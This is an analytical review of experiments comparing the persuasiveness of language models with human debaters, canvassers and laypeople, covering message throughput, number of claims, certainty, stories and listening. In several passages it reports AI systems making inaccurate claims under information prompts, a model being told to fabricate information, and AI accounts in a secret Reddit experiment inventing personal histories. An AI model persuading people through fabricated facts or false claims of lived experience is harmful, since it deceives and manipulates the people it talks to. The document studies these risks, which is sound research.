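To find more persuasive laypeople, Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament over three weeks. It began with 1,154 Prolific workers, who had 9,475 conversations with a separate group of persuadees. In each round, the workers with the highest estimated persuasiveness advanced, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the models.

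The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. On average, the elite debaters had competed for almost nine years. They voted on which policy stances to use and were paid to research them. Forty-three returned for coaching and a second experiment.

The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm, and a typical canvasser had spoken with members of the public about 10,000 times. They received the issues a week in advance and could prepare in their own time.

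| Group | People | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Notice | Paid research | Live practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | None | None | None |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | Prizes of £250 to £1,000, plus about £8 a conversation | 4 days | None | 3 hours |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Same prizes, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days | 8 hours | 1.5 hours |
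| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | Same prizes, plus about £10 a conversation | About 6 weeks | 16 hours | 7 hours |
| Canvassers, attitude experiment | 19 | £140 | Same prizes | 7 days | None | None |

The figures for the coached debaters' notice and research include what they had before the first experiment. Their live practice consisted of about 20 conversations during that experiment and about five with the models afterwards. The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the person's persuasiveness relative to the models, so someone half as persuasive as the models would earn £7.50. This gave tournament winners and debaters a reason to try hard in every conversation, even if they had no chance of a top prize. Someone who argued half-heartedly for a stance they disliked would also earn less.

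The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the attitude experiments, they were prompted to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion*. The humans initially had only their own judgement to rely on.

### How far the models led

The models were more persuasive than every group of humans. The table shows effects relative to the control group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

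| Human group | Persuasive effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Canvassers | 6.9 points (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |

The models' effect was about 12.9 points. Elite debaters achieved almost two-thirds of that, and random laypeople just over a third. An experiment that compares models only with unprepared volunteers will therefore considerably overstate the models' lead over the best humans.

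It is hard to tell why some human groups did better than others, because they differed in pay and preparation as well as talent. Some of the tournament winners' 2.5-point advantage over random laypeople may have come from practice and better pay. The tournament probably also rewarded luck, because winners had about 13 conversations each before they faced the models, and a mediocre persuader could easily have won by meeting a few unusually receptive persuadees.

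The canvassers' experience did not make them more persuasive than the tournament winners. But they usually talk to people in person, and here they had to type.

The models led on all ten stances, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The researchers also divided persuadees into 49 overlapping subgroups by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. The models had a statistically significant lead in 46 of them.

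The models' lead was larger among persuadees who initially agreed less with the stance. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, although people who already agreed also had less room to move. The lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

### What coaching changed

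The returning debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the models that had beaten them. They could talk to the models, read the models' prompts and see how much each of their own earlier conversations had changed the persuadee's opinion. They could also see what a model would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. Then they argued for the same stances again.

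They wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and contained more factual claims. But the estimated gain in persuasiveness was only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it could have been due to chance.

The coached debaters' effect was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the models still led by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7). Comparing this lead with the 4.6 points in the table would be misleading, because the table uses an average of the models across all three attitude experiments. Before coaching, the debaters trailed the models in their own experiment by 6.0 points.

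The gap therefore shrank by 1.9 points between the two experiments. Only about 1 point of this seems to come from the debaters' improvement, and the rest from the models doing slightly worse the second time. Even the 1-point gain can't be attributed to the tool alone, because the debaters also had extra research time and more practice, and there was no comparison group of returning debaters without coaching.

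Two days of coaching may be too little to change habits that debaters have built over years. But the debaters had seen the models' prompts and suggested replies, so they did not lose simply because they were unaware of the winning strategy. They performed as well as a model only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

### Whether any individual matched the models

Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual whose estimated persuasiveness was above the models' average, which was 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. The researchers calculated 318 estimates for 275 people, counting the 43 coached debaters once before coaching and once after. These estimates are useful because a group average could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the models.

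These estimates were deliberately cautious. Before coaching, each elite debater had only about 18 conversations. If changes in persuadees' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 18 conversations has a margin of error of about 9 points. The researchers therefore moved each person's estimate towards the group average, and moved it further when there was less evidence. This kept people from getting very high estimates by luck alone, but it also meant that even an exceptional persuader would have looked fairly ordinary.

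The researchers also estimated each person's effect without this adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models' average at the usual statistical threshold. If every human had been exactly as persuasive as the models, chance alone would have produced about 16, so these three are not good evidence that anyone was better.

They estimate that a new recruit from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of beating the models. This assumes that persuasiveness follows a bell curve within each group, and there is too little data to check that assumption for exceptionally persuasive people. The finding is stronger evidence that experts who can match the models are rare than that none exist.

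### Asking people to give money

The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK, and a control group had a non-political conversation.

The charity suited the canvassers because AppcoUK's team had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers again received £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Claude's prompt included an instruction to explain what donations achieve in practice.

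In the latest version of the paper, Claude raised donations by 21.3 points, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6. One point is a penny per person, so Claude raised about 15p more from each person than the canvassers. In the June version, the effects were 17.2 points for Claude and 6.4 for the canvassers. This change makes the exact size of Claude's lead less certain, but Claude was well ahead in both versions.

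The often quoted claim that a model was "nearly 3x more effective" comes from the June version. That ratio is very unstable because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points, and a true effect close to zero could make the ratio enormous. The 10.8-point difference between Claude and the canvassers (confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1) is more informative.

In the June analysis, the share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. Claude's donors also gave about 13p more on average. The two groups of donors may have included different kinds of people, so the 13p difference doesn't show how much more the same donor would have given after talking to Claude.

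Persuadees then rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging donations, such as stirring emotions or helping them plan to give. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although it was prompted to use only one. It may have used several of the others without instructions. But persuadees also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so they may have rated it higher on everything because they liked it.

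The canvassers' poor result was probably not due to arguing against their own convictions, since few of them are likely to have thought that donating to Save the Children was wrong. They were also making a familiar case. As professional fundraisers, though, they may have felt little personal commitment to the charity.

Much less money was at stake than in the canvassers' ordinary work. AppcoUK's earlier donors had given an average of about £36, while these persuadees were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus they had just received. A canvasser's ability to win a stranger's trust may matter more when the donation comes out of the stranger's own bank account.

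### Five to ten months later

Most of the change in attitudes had disappeared when the researchers questioned persuadees again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (about 15 per cent of the initial effect), and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4 (about 5 per cent).

The models' lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. They still did better in relative terms, but a shift of 1.9 points on a 0–100 scale is small. If votes follow these ratings, a campaign trying to change votes would gain much more from conversations shortly before an election than from those held the previous winter.

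Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the four experiments but not the follow-up, so its results call for more caution. People who answer a survey months later may also differ from those who don't. The results support the claim that most of the effect fades more strongly than the claim that models' influence lasts longer than humans'.

The effects of in-person canvassing may last longer. The researchers cite field experiments by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which long conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes. Those experiments did not compare canvassers with models, but they suggest that a human's influence may not always fade as quickly as it did in these chats.

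### Whether sincere experts could have matched the models

The debaters voted for stances they expected to argue well, even if they did not believe them. For example, a debater who opposes a higher pension age might still vote to argue for it because the figures are easy to explain. Since everyone argued for the same stances, the debaters' choice may have helped their opponents as much as them.

The debaters probably did not all agree with all ten stances. Few people would support the whole list, which included allowing more immigrants and abolishing the two-child limit on benefits, but also keeping the monarchy and imposing tougher penalties on peaceful protesters who block roads. The main text of the paper does not report the persuaders' own views, so the share who believed what they argued is unknown.

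It is still possible to calculate how much sincerity would have to matter to explain the models' lead. Assume that half the debaters disbelieved the side they argued. For the believers to match the models' 12.9 points, the others must have managed only 3.7, because

0.5 × 12.9 + 0.5 × 3.7 = 8.3 points,

which is the debaters' average. Believing the stance would then have made a debater 9.2 points more persuasive. Under the mixture formula, the gain needed is the models' lead divided by the share of persuaders who did not believe their side.

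The next table applies the same assumption to every group. The last column shows the gain needed if the models' true lead was the lower bound of its confidence interval. The figures for coached debaters use the models in the experiment with those debaters.

| Human group | Effect of those who disbelieved their side | Gain from sincerity needed | Gain needed for the smallest lead in the interval |
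|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | −3.5 points | 16.4 points | 13.4 points |
| Tournament winners | 1.6 points | 11.2 points | 8.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 3.7 points | 9.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 5.6 points | 8.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Canvassers | 1.0 point | 11.8 points | 8.6 points |

Debating tournaments suggest that believing one's side adds about 1 to 4 points, though they don't rule out a gain near 8. If all the elite debaters had believed their side, a gain of 1 to 4 points would have raised their average by half a point to 2 points, and the models would still have led by 2.6 to 4.1 points. Sincerity is an especially poor explanation for the models' lead over random laypeople, because it would require laypeople who disbelieved their side to have pushed people away from it.

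The comparison is closest for the coached debaters. A gain of 8 points from sincerity would have brought them almost level with the models, and a smaller gain would be enough if the models' true lead was near the bottom of its interval. But skilled debaters regularly argue for sides they did not choose, so they should lose less by it than most people do, and a gain as large as 8 points is less likely for them.

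The gain the elite debaters would need also depends on the assumption that half the debaters disbelieved their side. It falls to 6.1 points if three-quarters did and rises to 18.4 if a quarter did. With a quarter, those who disbelieved their side would also have to move people 5.5 points in the wrong direction. The smaller share may have been more realistic by the end, because the coached debaters had spent about 16 hours researching the stances, and people who prepare a case tend to find its supporting facts more believable.

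If sincerity made debaters 9.2 points more persuasive, those who agreed with more of the stances should also have had better results. Suppose each debater had an even chance of believing each of the ten stances, independently of the others, and argued for all of them equally often. Differences in sincerity alone would then give debaters' average persuasiveness a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no differences between elite debaters beyond chance. This is slight evidence against such a large gain, but with 18 conversations per debater, the analysis could easily have missed differences of 1.5 points.

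The models may have been at a similar disadvantage, because some of the ten stances may have opposed their default positions. We don't know how much this lowered their average.

Repeating the experiment with the crossed design could settle much of this. Asking the original debaters for their views now would be less informative, because they have already researched and argued these cases and may have come to believe them.

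### What an expert could do outside the experiment

The persuaders didn't have to attract attention, because the persuadees were paid volunteers and most people in a paid study will read what their partner writes. People approached on a doorstep or a social media site can leave almost immediately. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that turning the ability to persuade into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

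Everyone was also talking to a stranger. A local councillor may persuade a neighbour because he has known her for years and trusts her. The experiment removed that advantage from the humans without removing a similar one from the models. It also didn't test long-term relationships with chatbots, so it can't show whether humans or models gain more from familiarity.

Having to type instead of speak probably put some experts at a disadvantage, especially the canvassers. The ban on pasting and the strict turn-taking may also explain part of the gap, since experts couldn't send a saved list of facts or answer an objection as soon as it occurred to them.

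Speech might help human persuaders less than expected. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages. In another study, listening attentively and without judgement did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared humans with models, which can now also speak.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the models won but calls the set-ups "quite contrived". Linch also thinks the donation study overstates its result because it concerned fractions of a pound. Linch places current models somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, based more on the limited effects visible in the world than on experiments.

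This doesn't contradict the experimental results, because Linch counts building relationships, capturing attention and influencing large audiences as persuasion. A model can be better than a debater in a 14-minute chat and worse at the rest of a campaigner's job. But limited effects in the world are only weak evidence of limited ability, because companies may not have tried to use models this way, or people may not have noticed when they did.

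Linch also gives a reason to think experiments understate what models can do. OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from r/changemyview, while the secret Zurich experiment on the same forum put AI replies at about the 98th. The comparison is weak, since the Zurich system chose the best of 16 drafts, used several models and invented personal histories. Linch considers the deception realistic, because people who use models to manipulate others will not follow research ethics. A human campaigner willing to lie about their own life might also do better than the experts in these experiments, but the experiments did not test this.

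## Why language models gain an advantage

Training, money and preparation did not make the expert persuaders as persuasive as the models. This may be because models give people more information in the same conversation, or because they sound more certain than people do. Which explanation is right matters for people who speak for themselves, because believing in a cause may make them sound more certain but doesn't help them type information faster. People who have lived with an issue also have experiences to talk about.

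### Models slowed to human speed

Throughput is how much text a persuader can produce in a given time. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, or 34 words a minute. The models produced 294 words almost instantly. In the experiment with coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a group of conversations in which the models had to write short messages and wait before sending them.

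The waiting times varied at random around 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because models only loosely follow an instruction to write a certain number of words. The researchers therefore changed the length they asked for each day:

next target = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the intended average length (51 words), p is the share of planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The final average was 55 words.

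| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Distance behind unrestricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points |
| Restricted models | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points |
| Unrestricted models | 294 | Under 1 | n/a |

When the models were restricted, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because persuadees were randomly assigned to restricted or unrestricted models, the restriction must have caused most or all of the drop. This is the best evidence that the models' lead over experts depends on throughput.

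The restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, since persuadees stayed for 6.4 turns with the restricted models and 6.5 with the unrestricted ones. Multiplying turns by average message length gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted models, 350 for the restricted ones, and 280 for the coached debaters, whose conversations lasted only 4.7 turns. The restricted models' messages were about as long as the debaters', but the models wrote about a quarter more text per conversation.

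Throughput also explains less of the models' lead over ordinary people. Random laypeople trailed the models by 8.2 points, and the restriction reduced the models' persuasiveness by only 4.2, so even a restricted model would probably beat laypeople by about 4 points. That estimate combines different experiments, and laypeople may write less than debaters.

Much of the models' throughput advantage may come from making people type. People usually speak at about 150 words a minute, more than four times the debaters' writing speed, and a model can't speak much faster and still be understood. The models' lead could be smaller in spoken conversation, although speaking also changes many other things.

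### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that throughput matters because it lets a persuader make more fact-checkable claims. They used an automated system to find the claims in each message and check them by searching the web. Unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation, and restricted models made about 12.

Persuadees' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. The restriction lowered ratings of how strong the partner's arguments were and how much persuadees had learned by about 12 points each on a 0–100 scale. It lowered ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was by only 6 to 7 points. Persuadees also rated the restricted models 7.5 points more human-like, but this evidently didn't make up for the missing information.

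The researchers then compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 conditions, covering human groups and models. Differences in the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average effects (R² = 0.89). On this scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

This close fit doesn't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims on its own. Elite debaters made more claims than laypeople, but they also had more training and preparation, which could explain why they were more persuasive. The fit was equally close among the human groups alone, but these two experiments had only four such groups. With four groups, a fit at least that close would occur by chance about 6 times in 100.

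Comparing individual conversations creates another problem. A curious persuadee may be easier to persuade and may also ask for more details, and so hear more claims. The number of claims would then predict persuasion even if the extra claims had no effect.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of claims can account for the effect of coaching. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies that debaters made about 3 claims before coaching and 4.6 after. The unrestricted models made 37 claims and led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points. Going from 3 claims to 37 takes about 3.6 doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 1.7 points. Going from 3 to 4.6 is about 0.6 of a doubling, which predicts a gain of about 1 point, the same as the estimated effect of coaching.

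But the restricted models made 12 claims to the coached debaters' 4.6, so by the same calculation the models should have led by 2.3 points. Instead, the two groups were level, and 2.3 points is outside the confidence interval. Similarly, when the researchers' own analysis includes the restricted models, humans are 1.4 points more persuasive than models that make the same number of claims, although that difference could be due to chance.

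One possible reason is that a claim needs some explanation to be persuasive. A statistic alone, for example, may persuade less than one with a sentence on why it matters. The restricted models fitted about two claims into each 55-word message, while the coached debaters made about one in 59 words. The restriction may also have harmed the models' writing in ways that counting claims doesn't capture.

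If extra claims do help, each one might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They also suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to think of objections. Opinions changed in that way usually fade faster, but the models' effects lasted at least as well as humans' did in relative terms.

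### Why accuracy mattered less than number

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, probably because persuadees could rarely tell them apart. Persuadees' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

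True answers had an advantage in the quiz and advice experiments because many people knew enough to catch a false claim. Most people don't know how much a change in the pension age would save, and they have no time to look it up during a chat.

*The levers of political persuasion* (2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 models, each randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies. The prompt that told models to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

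The information prompt also made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

The false claims seem to have been a side effect of producing so many claims rather than the reason the prompt worked. In one test, researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but it became no more persuasive. Because that increase was small, the test is only weak evidence about how persuasive a model that lied constantly could be.

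Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the restricted models, which made 25 fewer claims, would have lost 7.5 points, but they lost 4.2. Extra claims probably matter less once a persuader has made many, which is a reason to use a logarithmic scale for the number of claims.

Other results from the same experiments show that the number of claims only partly explains persuasiveness. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent the reply it chose. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 points of the gain. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across the study's conditions,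 and 75 per cent among models trained by commercial developers for general use.

### When information prompts backfire

Telling a model to supply more information doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people in the United States. The chatbots discussed raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college tuition. Half the chatbots had a prompt telling them to supply information, and the other half were told only to persuade. The first experiment copied its information prompt from *The levers of political persuasion*.

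In the second experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's initial view. The table shows how much each model increased the percentage of people who took its side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

| Model | Information prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 points | 17.4 points |
| Grok 4 | 13.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 points | 15.9 points |
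| GPT-5 | 11.0 points | 20.4 points |

The information prompt helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect by almost half. In the first experiment, it lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, and the gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 were under 1 point and could easily have been due to chance. The drop for the GPT models is therefore better established than the gain for the others. With all models combined, the information prompt had no clear advantage in either experiment.

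Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten persuasive strategies. Use of explicit sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone sign a petition, had the strongest positive association. GPT-5 made calls to action unusually often with the plain prompt, which might explain why it did so well.

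These associations are hard to interpret because a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only after the other person has begun to agree. A combative style was associated with less opinion change, but a chatbot may argue harder because the other person is resisting. The researchers warn against treating any of these associations as causal.

The ratings also measured how prominent sources and numbers were, not how many claims a model made. The median conversation in the second experiment contained 757 words from the chatbot, so a model with the plain prompt may already have made many claims. The benchmark results are therefore compatible with models gaining an advantage by making more claims in the same time, but they do show that the same prompt can make one model more persuasive and another less persuasive.

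GPT-5.4 was given an information prompt in the expert contests. If it responds to such prompts as GPT-5 did, the contests understated how persuasive it can be.

### Words that express certainty

Another explanation is that models win because they sound sure of themselves. Liu and colleagues examined this by counting three kinds of words in the quiz where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders argued for right or wrong answers. Maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", express the highest degree of something. Boosters, such as "deeply", express a high degree. Hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", express caution.

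They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. For maximizers, the calculation multiplies how much more often Claude used them than humans did by how much compliance rose with their use. Maximizers accounted for an estimated 1.4 points of Claude's lead of about 8 points. Of the five features in the combined analysis, only maximizers made a statistically significant contribution. Boosters and hedges contributed almost nothing.

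Length may have contributed more. Claude wrote an average of 70 words on each question, compared with 14 for humans. In the same analysis, the estimated contribution of total word count was 4.8 points, over three times that of maximizers, but its confidence interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9. The estimate was imprecise partly because Claude wrote so much more than most people that it's hard to separate the effect of length from that of other differences between Claude and humans. The analysis therefore gives some support to conviction as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out a larger role for throughput.

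DeepSeek v3 gives further reason for doubt because it used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. Liu and colleagues estimate that its confident style made it more persuasive and that other features of its writing made it less so. They also caution that maximizers may only be a sign of some other feature of the models' writing, and that counting words ignores context. "Totally", for example, may express certainty about an answer or appear in an unrelated friendly remark.

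The expert contests provide less support for conviction as an explanation of the models' advantage. The models used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human persuaders, which should have favored the humans if strong words were the main source of persuasion. The models also used fewer hedges. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' lead.

Both results may be right, because the tasks were different. A persuader's certainty is better evidence about the answer to a quiz question than about whether the UK should keep the monarchy. The models also differed, since the expert contests did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek v3.

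The expert result is discouraging for people arguing for what they believe. Sincere belief might lead them to use more emphatic words, but the human persuaders already used more of these words than the models did and were still less persuasive.

### Admitting doubt

Confidence can even get in the way. Hagmann and Loewenstein (2018), in *Persuasion with Motivated Beliefs*, argue that people protect beliefs they care about by deciding how far to trust a message before they have heard it. They describe the updated belief as a mixture:

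new belief = (1 − D) × belief justified by the message + D × old belief

Suppose a listener estimates some percentage at 40, and a persuader's evidence justifies 60. If D is the strength of the listener's defences, from 0 to 1, then with D at 0.5 the new estimate is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50. If the persuader first admits some doubt, the evidence may look weaker and justify only 56. But if the admission also lowers D to 0.25, the new estimate is 0.75 × 56 + 0.25 × 40 = 52. Admitting doubt helps here because it lowers the listener's defences enough to outweigh the loss in evidence. If the listener had no defences to begin with, the admission would only lower the new estimate from 60 to 56.

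The researchers tested this with 606 people, who estimated figures about divisive issues, such as the percentage of women who regret having an abortion. They earned more for accurate estimates. Each person then read another participant's message arguing for a higher or lower figure and could revise their estimate. Some first saw a statement in which the writer admitted not being completely convinced and said it was understandable that others would give a different figure. The arguments came from the same ten messages in every condition.

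Among people with strong views on the related policy, those who saw the statement moved about 17.6 points towards the writer's position, compared with 13.0 for those who saw only the argument. Among people without strong views, those who saw the statement moved less (12.3 points, compared with 19.5), though that difference was less certain. Across both groups, admitting doubt added 2.4 points, which could have been due to chance.

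The benefit of expressing doubt therefore seems to depend on the listener. This fits the theory, but in the statement the writer also acknowledged other people's views and mentioned having thought carefully, so the doubt itself may not have been what helped. The experiment used single written messages, and a persuader who keeps expressing doubt throughout a conversation might do worse. Chen and colleagues found that hedging was associated with less opinion change.

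A human persuader may admit doubt more sincerely than a model, but in a text chat both can write the same sentence. The quickest way to copy this advantage would be to tell the model in its prompt to admit doubt.

### Stories, shared values and listening

People who speak for themselves might make up for their lower throughput by telling personal stories, appealing to values they share with the listener, or asking questions and listening to the answers. Most human persuaders in the expert contests already relied on such methods. After 71 per cent of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts.

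The models still led by 6.0 points (4.4 to 7.6) in conversations where humans relied mainly on stories. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which humans relied mainly on information. But the persuaders chose their own strategies, so those who relied on stories may have done so because they had few facts. They also described their own approach, and may have judged it differently from someone reading the transcript.

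This result is harder to apply to people who speak for themselves, because the debaters argued assigned positions. A debater who has never needed benefits has no first-hand story about the two-child limit, and someone who wants less immigration may have no true story that supports more immigration. People trailed by 6.0 points when they used these methods for assigned causes, but people with a personal reason to support a cause might use them better.

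Telling models to use these strategies has not worked especially well. In *The levers of political persuasion*, models were less persuasive when told to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's moral values than when given only the basic instruction. They were also less persuasive when told to use deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and exchanges personal experiences with the other person. But a model has no personal experiences to exchange, so this result is weak evidence of how well deep canvassing works when people use it.

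In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change people's minds about immigration in one experiment and about teachers' political views in the classroom in another. Some participants read a general message, and others read one tailored to them. The rest had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a technique that involves listening to people and helping them find their own reasons to change.

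Argyle and colleagues expected motivational interviewing to work best and the general message to work worst. All four methods changed opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, but they found no clear evidence that the tailored message or either conversation worked better than the general message. The two experiments, with about 1,800 people each, could detect differences of 2 points or more but might have missed smaller ones.

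*The levers of political persuasion*, by contrast, found a clear benefit from conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. In a conversation, a model can both give more information and respond to the other person, so this comparison can't show which caused the benefit.

Models also readily produce the phrases of a good listener. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 reply to old posts from r/changemyview. Nearly every reply expressed trust in the poster, with phrases such as the one in the paper's title. Human comments that had changed a poster's mind seldom expressed trust this way and more often shared knowledge or pointed out similarities.

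In 83 per cent of comparisons, paid raters thought the model's reply was more likely than the successful human comment to change the poster's view. But the posters never saw the models' replies, so Dönmez and Falenska could not measure whether those replies would have changed their minds. If a model writes "I understand your perspective" in almost every reply, the phrase is also little evidence that it paid attention to a particular person.

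### What canvassing shows about listening

The best evidence for these human methods comes from canvassing. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three field experiments on whether personal conversations can reduce prejudice towards groups such as immigrants. These conversations combine listening, personal stories and direct contact with another person, so we can't tell from their lasting effects which part is responsible.

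In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) found that adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Listening could be expected to help because a good listener may make people think harder, feel less defensive and take a better view of the persuader. Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* reports that listening can improve the connection between two people, and suggests that personal stories may matter more for changing minds.

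Humans are therefore unlikely to overcome a lead of several points by listening. Listening may still help a persuader learn which argument matters to someone, or keep a reluctant person talking. An experiment that pays people to talk will understate the second benefit.

### Telling a story and having lived it

Humans may have an advantage in telling stories, but a model can tell them too. It can honestly describe a real patient's long wait for an operation if it makes clear whose story it is. It can also falsely claim to have been the patient, just as the AI accounts in the secret Reddit experiment claimed other experiences they never had. In an anonymous chat, the reader usually can't tell whether the writer lived through the events, read about them or made them up.

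Real experience still helps human persuaders in ways that don't depend on wording. A nurse can answer an unexpected question about her night shifts from memory. A model pretending to be a nurse can invent a plausible answer, but it may contradict something the model wrote earlier. Outside an anonymous chat, people can also check where the nurse works, ask her colleagues about her or see whether she acts on what she says.

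An experiment could separate the effect of a story from the effect of believing that the speaker lived it. All readers would see the same true story, but some would learn that it happened to the writer and others that the writer was retelling someone else's experience. If both versions worked equally well, a model could get most of the story's persuasive effect without claiming to have lived it. If the personal version worked better, people who had lived the story would have an advantage that a model could not match without falsely claiming the experience.

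The researchers could hold live conversations in which persuadees can ask questions, and compare people who had lived the story with people and models that had only read it. They would need to give everyone enough time and keep message lengths similar, or the models' ability to write more in the same time could hide the benefit of first-hand experience.
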